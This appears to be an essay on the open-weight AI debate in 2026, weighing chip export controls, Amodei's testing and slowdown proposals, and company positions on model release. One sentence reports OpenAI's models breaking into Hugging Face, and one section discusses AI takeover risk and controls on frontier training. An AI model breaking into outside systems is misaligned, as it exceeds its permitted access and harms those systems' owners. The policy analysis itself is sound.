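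Chip controls can therefore reduce this kind of misuse only by delaying the training of the model that attackers later download. The length of that delay depends on the fastest developer willing to publish. If the controls set Moonshot and Zhipu back by a year, attackers would have to wait a year only if nobody else published a similar model sooner. But Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, and its Ergo is not far behind K3.1 Pro. As long as American companies publish models that good, controls aimed at China will delay attackers much less than they delay Chinese developers. The delay might be longer for hacking or biology if American companies filter their training data or hold back models that fail their own tests.

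Chip controls affect a rival state more because it needs chips to run its models as well as to train them. In January Amodei listed undemocratic countries with large data centres as a separate, smaller danger, since they could run frontier models at scale without being able to build better ones. An army that wanted millions of AI agents working on weapons and strategy would need huge clusters of chips even if it got the model free.

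Repression may need far less. Suppose a government wants a model like Kimi K3 to read 1,000 tokens of messages a day, about 750 words, from each of a billion people. At two FLOP per weight in use:

1 billion × 1,000 × 2 × 104 billion ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 6,000 of them would be enough, a tiny fraction of what China already has. Analysing video or following up on each suspicious message would take many more chips. Still, this calculation suggests chip controls are better suited to keeping China from overtaking the United States than to preventing surveillance with models it already has, both of which are part of Amodei's main worry.

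### When openness matters

Amodei is right that openness makes little difference to the danger from a model that a rival state builds. The state can give the model to its army whether or not it publishes the weights. Publishing them might even reduce the danger a little, because other countries could then study the model and use it to defend themselves.

The argument doesn't work for American models. If an American company published weights as capable as the best closed model, China's army could run them without training a model of its own. Amodei's June proposal would require developers to protect their weights, and he wanted the government to help them defend against major attackers. If it matters that China doesn't steal Claude's weights, it also matters whether another American company publishes weights that are just as good. This matters little while American companies keep their best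 models closed, but would become important if they started to publish them.

Some critics reject Amodei's ranking of the threats. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Amodei had conceded that the Chinese people were the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. But he fears for other countries because of what an overwhelming military advantage would allow, and in January he ranked the democracies that lead in AI as the next most worrying group after the Chinese Communist Party. The objection is a reason to doubt that the United States should have such an advantage either, but it doesn't affect whether chip controls would slow China down.

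The claim that openness matters less is much weaker for misuse, and Amodei accepts that open weights may carry more risk. His point about legitimate businesses shows only that a ban on using open-weight models would not stop the people he fears. But a limit on publishing can keep criminals from getting the weights, if the developer obeys it.

He would address misuse, which he ranks as the lesser danger, by testing models before developers publish their weights. Neither the United States nor China requires such testing yet, so misuse is the danger that still lacks his preferred control.

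*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible. It warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors. It recommends basing regulation on capability, risk and whether a control can be enforced, rather than on openness alone. Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike follows the same principle, but Moonshot can ignore such a test, so the test is not yet enforceable.

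### Is frontier training the more urgent danger?

Some people who worry about losing control of AI think the argument about open weights is a distraction from what the leading companies are training. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives several reasons to think that open-weight models add little to the risk of an AI takeover. Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, so the big companies don't have a safe technology that hobbyists could spoil. If those companies did solve alignment, their models would still be about six months ahead of the open-weight ones, which would give them time to warn everyone and prepare. Even after that, the blogger expects defence to have the advantage. He is neutral about open weights overall. He predicts that they probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but sees no need to put political effort into banning them now.

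The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Limits on release would not have stopped OpenAI's own models from breaking into Hugging Face in July. Later that month, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them.

The argument depends on the leading companies keeping their lead, and slowing them down could shorten it. *It Is Untenable* warns that open models may be much riskier if the frontier slows. A 90-day pause by closed developers would halve a six-month lead if open-weight developers continued at full speed. They learn from the frontier through distillation and published methods, so they would probably slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. The argument also concerns a takeover by AI, and a six-month lead is much less reassuring when the threat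 is biological weapons.

Amodei has moved some way towards this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he wrote that he still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but that developers had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises the laws he proposed:

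- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

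Most of these rules would apply before anyone decided whether to publish the weights, so they could prevent an accident inside a company, which a test before release might come too late to stop. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

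He still supports chip controls, and in the same essay he backed three bills to tighten them, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. By his reasoning the two policies fit together, because American companies can slow down for longer if China is further behind. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

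### Where the companies stand

The July letter makes the industry look more united than it is, because its signatories could still disagree about when a restriction would stop being premature. OpenAI signed in late July. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible, but OpenAI clearly doesn't regard every open release as harmless.

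The companies disagree more openly about chips. Nvidia opposes most of the controls. Microsoft urged the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the diffusion rule's limits on sales to friendly countries, and that November it backed a bill that would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In comments to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI supported keeping a version of the diffusion rule that shut China out, while Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud companies too heavily. These positions predate the rule of November 2026 and may have changed.

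| Company | Limit release? | Limit chips? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only for models that fail mandatory tests | Yes, more tightly | Sells closed models, and gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter, but warns about models that are good at hacking | Supported limits on China in 2025 | Sells closed models and publishes some smaller ones |
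| Google | Signed the letter | Accepted the aim in 2025 but wanted lighter rules | Sells closed models and cloud services, and designs its own chips |
| Meta | Signed the letter, but keeps some models closed | No prominent campaign either way | Earns its money from advertising, so can afford to give models away |
| Microsoft | Signed the letter | For China, but not for friendly countries | Rents out servers that run open and closed models, and needs chips itself |
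| Nvidia | No. Its chief executive led the letter | No | Sells the chips |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Publishes its models, but delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks | Protested when Washington put it on the Entity List | Sells subscriptions and hosted use, and needs more chips |

Nvidia's two positions both increase demand for its chips. Truth on the Market describes a familiar strategy in which a company helps make a complementary product cheap so that customers buy more of what it sells. Free models complement chips because everyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it.

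Zhipu earns money from its models even though it gives the weights away. It charges $18 to $168 a month for coding subscriptions and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3 through its API. Delaying the release of the weights by two weeks cost it little because customers could already pay to use the model. A compulsory delay of several months might even increase its sales.

A company's interests don't always predict its position. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, yet they signed the letter and left Anthropic to defend that business alone. Signing didn't oblige them to publish anything, and refusing would have brought them the criticism that Anthropic received.

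### What a commercial interest can show

Yann LeCun, Meta's former AI chief, claimed on 22 November that Amodei had exaggerated AI's dangers ever since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press, although NDTV notes that historians have questioned parts of that story.

Even if LeCun were right about Amodei's motives, that would not show that open-weight models are safe. CAISI's tests provide evidence about whether GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and Anthropic's share price has no bearing on that question. Nvidia's claim that the controls strengthen Huawei can likewise be checked against Huawei's output, whatever Nvidia stands to earn.

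When a company has an interest in the outcome, there is good reason to rely less on claims that outsiders can't check, such as Anthropic's count of the exchanges Chinese companies had with Claude, and to look for what the company has left out. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow, sometimes apparently on purpose.

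Actions that cost a company money are somewhat better evidence of what its leaders believe. Anthropic delayed its next model, and the tests Amodei wants would apply to Claude. But Anthropic can afford testing more easily than a smaller rival, and a reputation for safety may win it customers. It also went public in November, in the largest initial offering in history, so investors were paying attention to what its chief executive wrote.

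Interests matter most in deciding who should apply a control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. He still objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down. Even a sincere chief executive could misjudge a rival's model, or his own, when billions of dollars depend on the result. The same objection applies to Zhipu, which decided for itself that two weeks of testing was enough for GLM-5.3.
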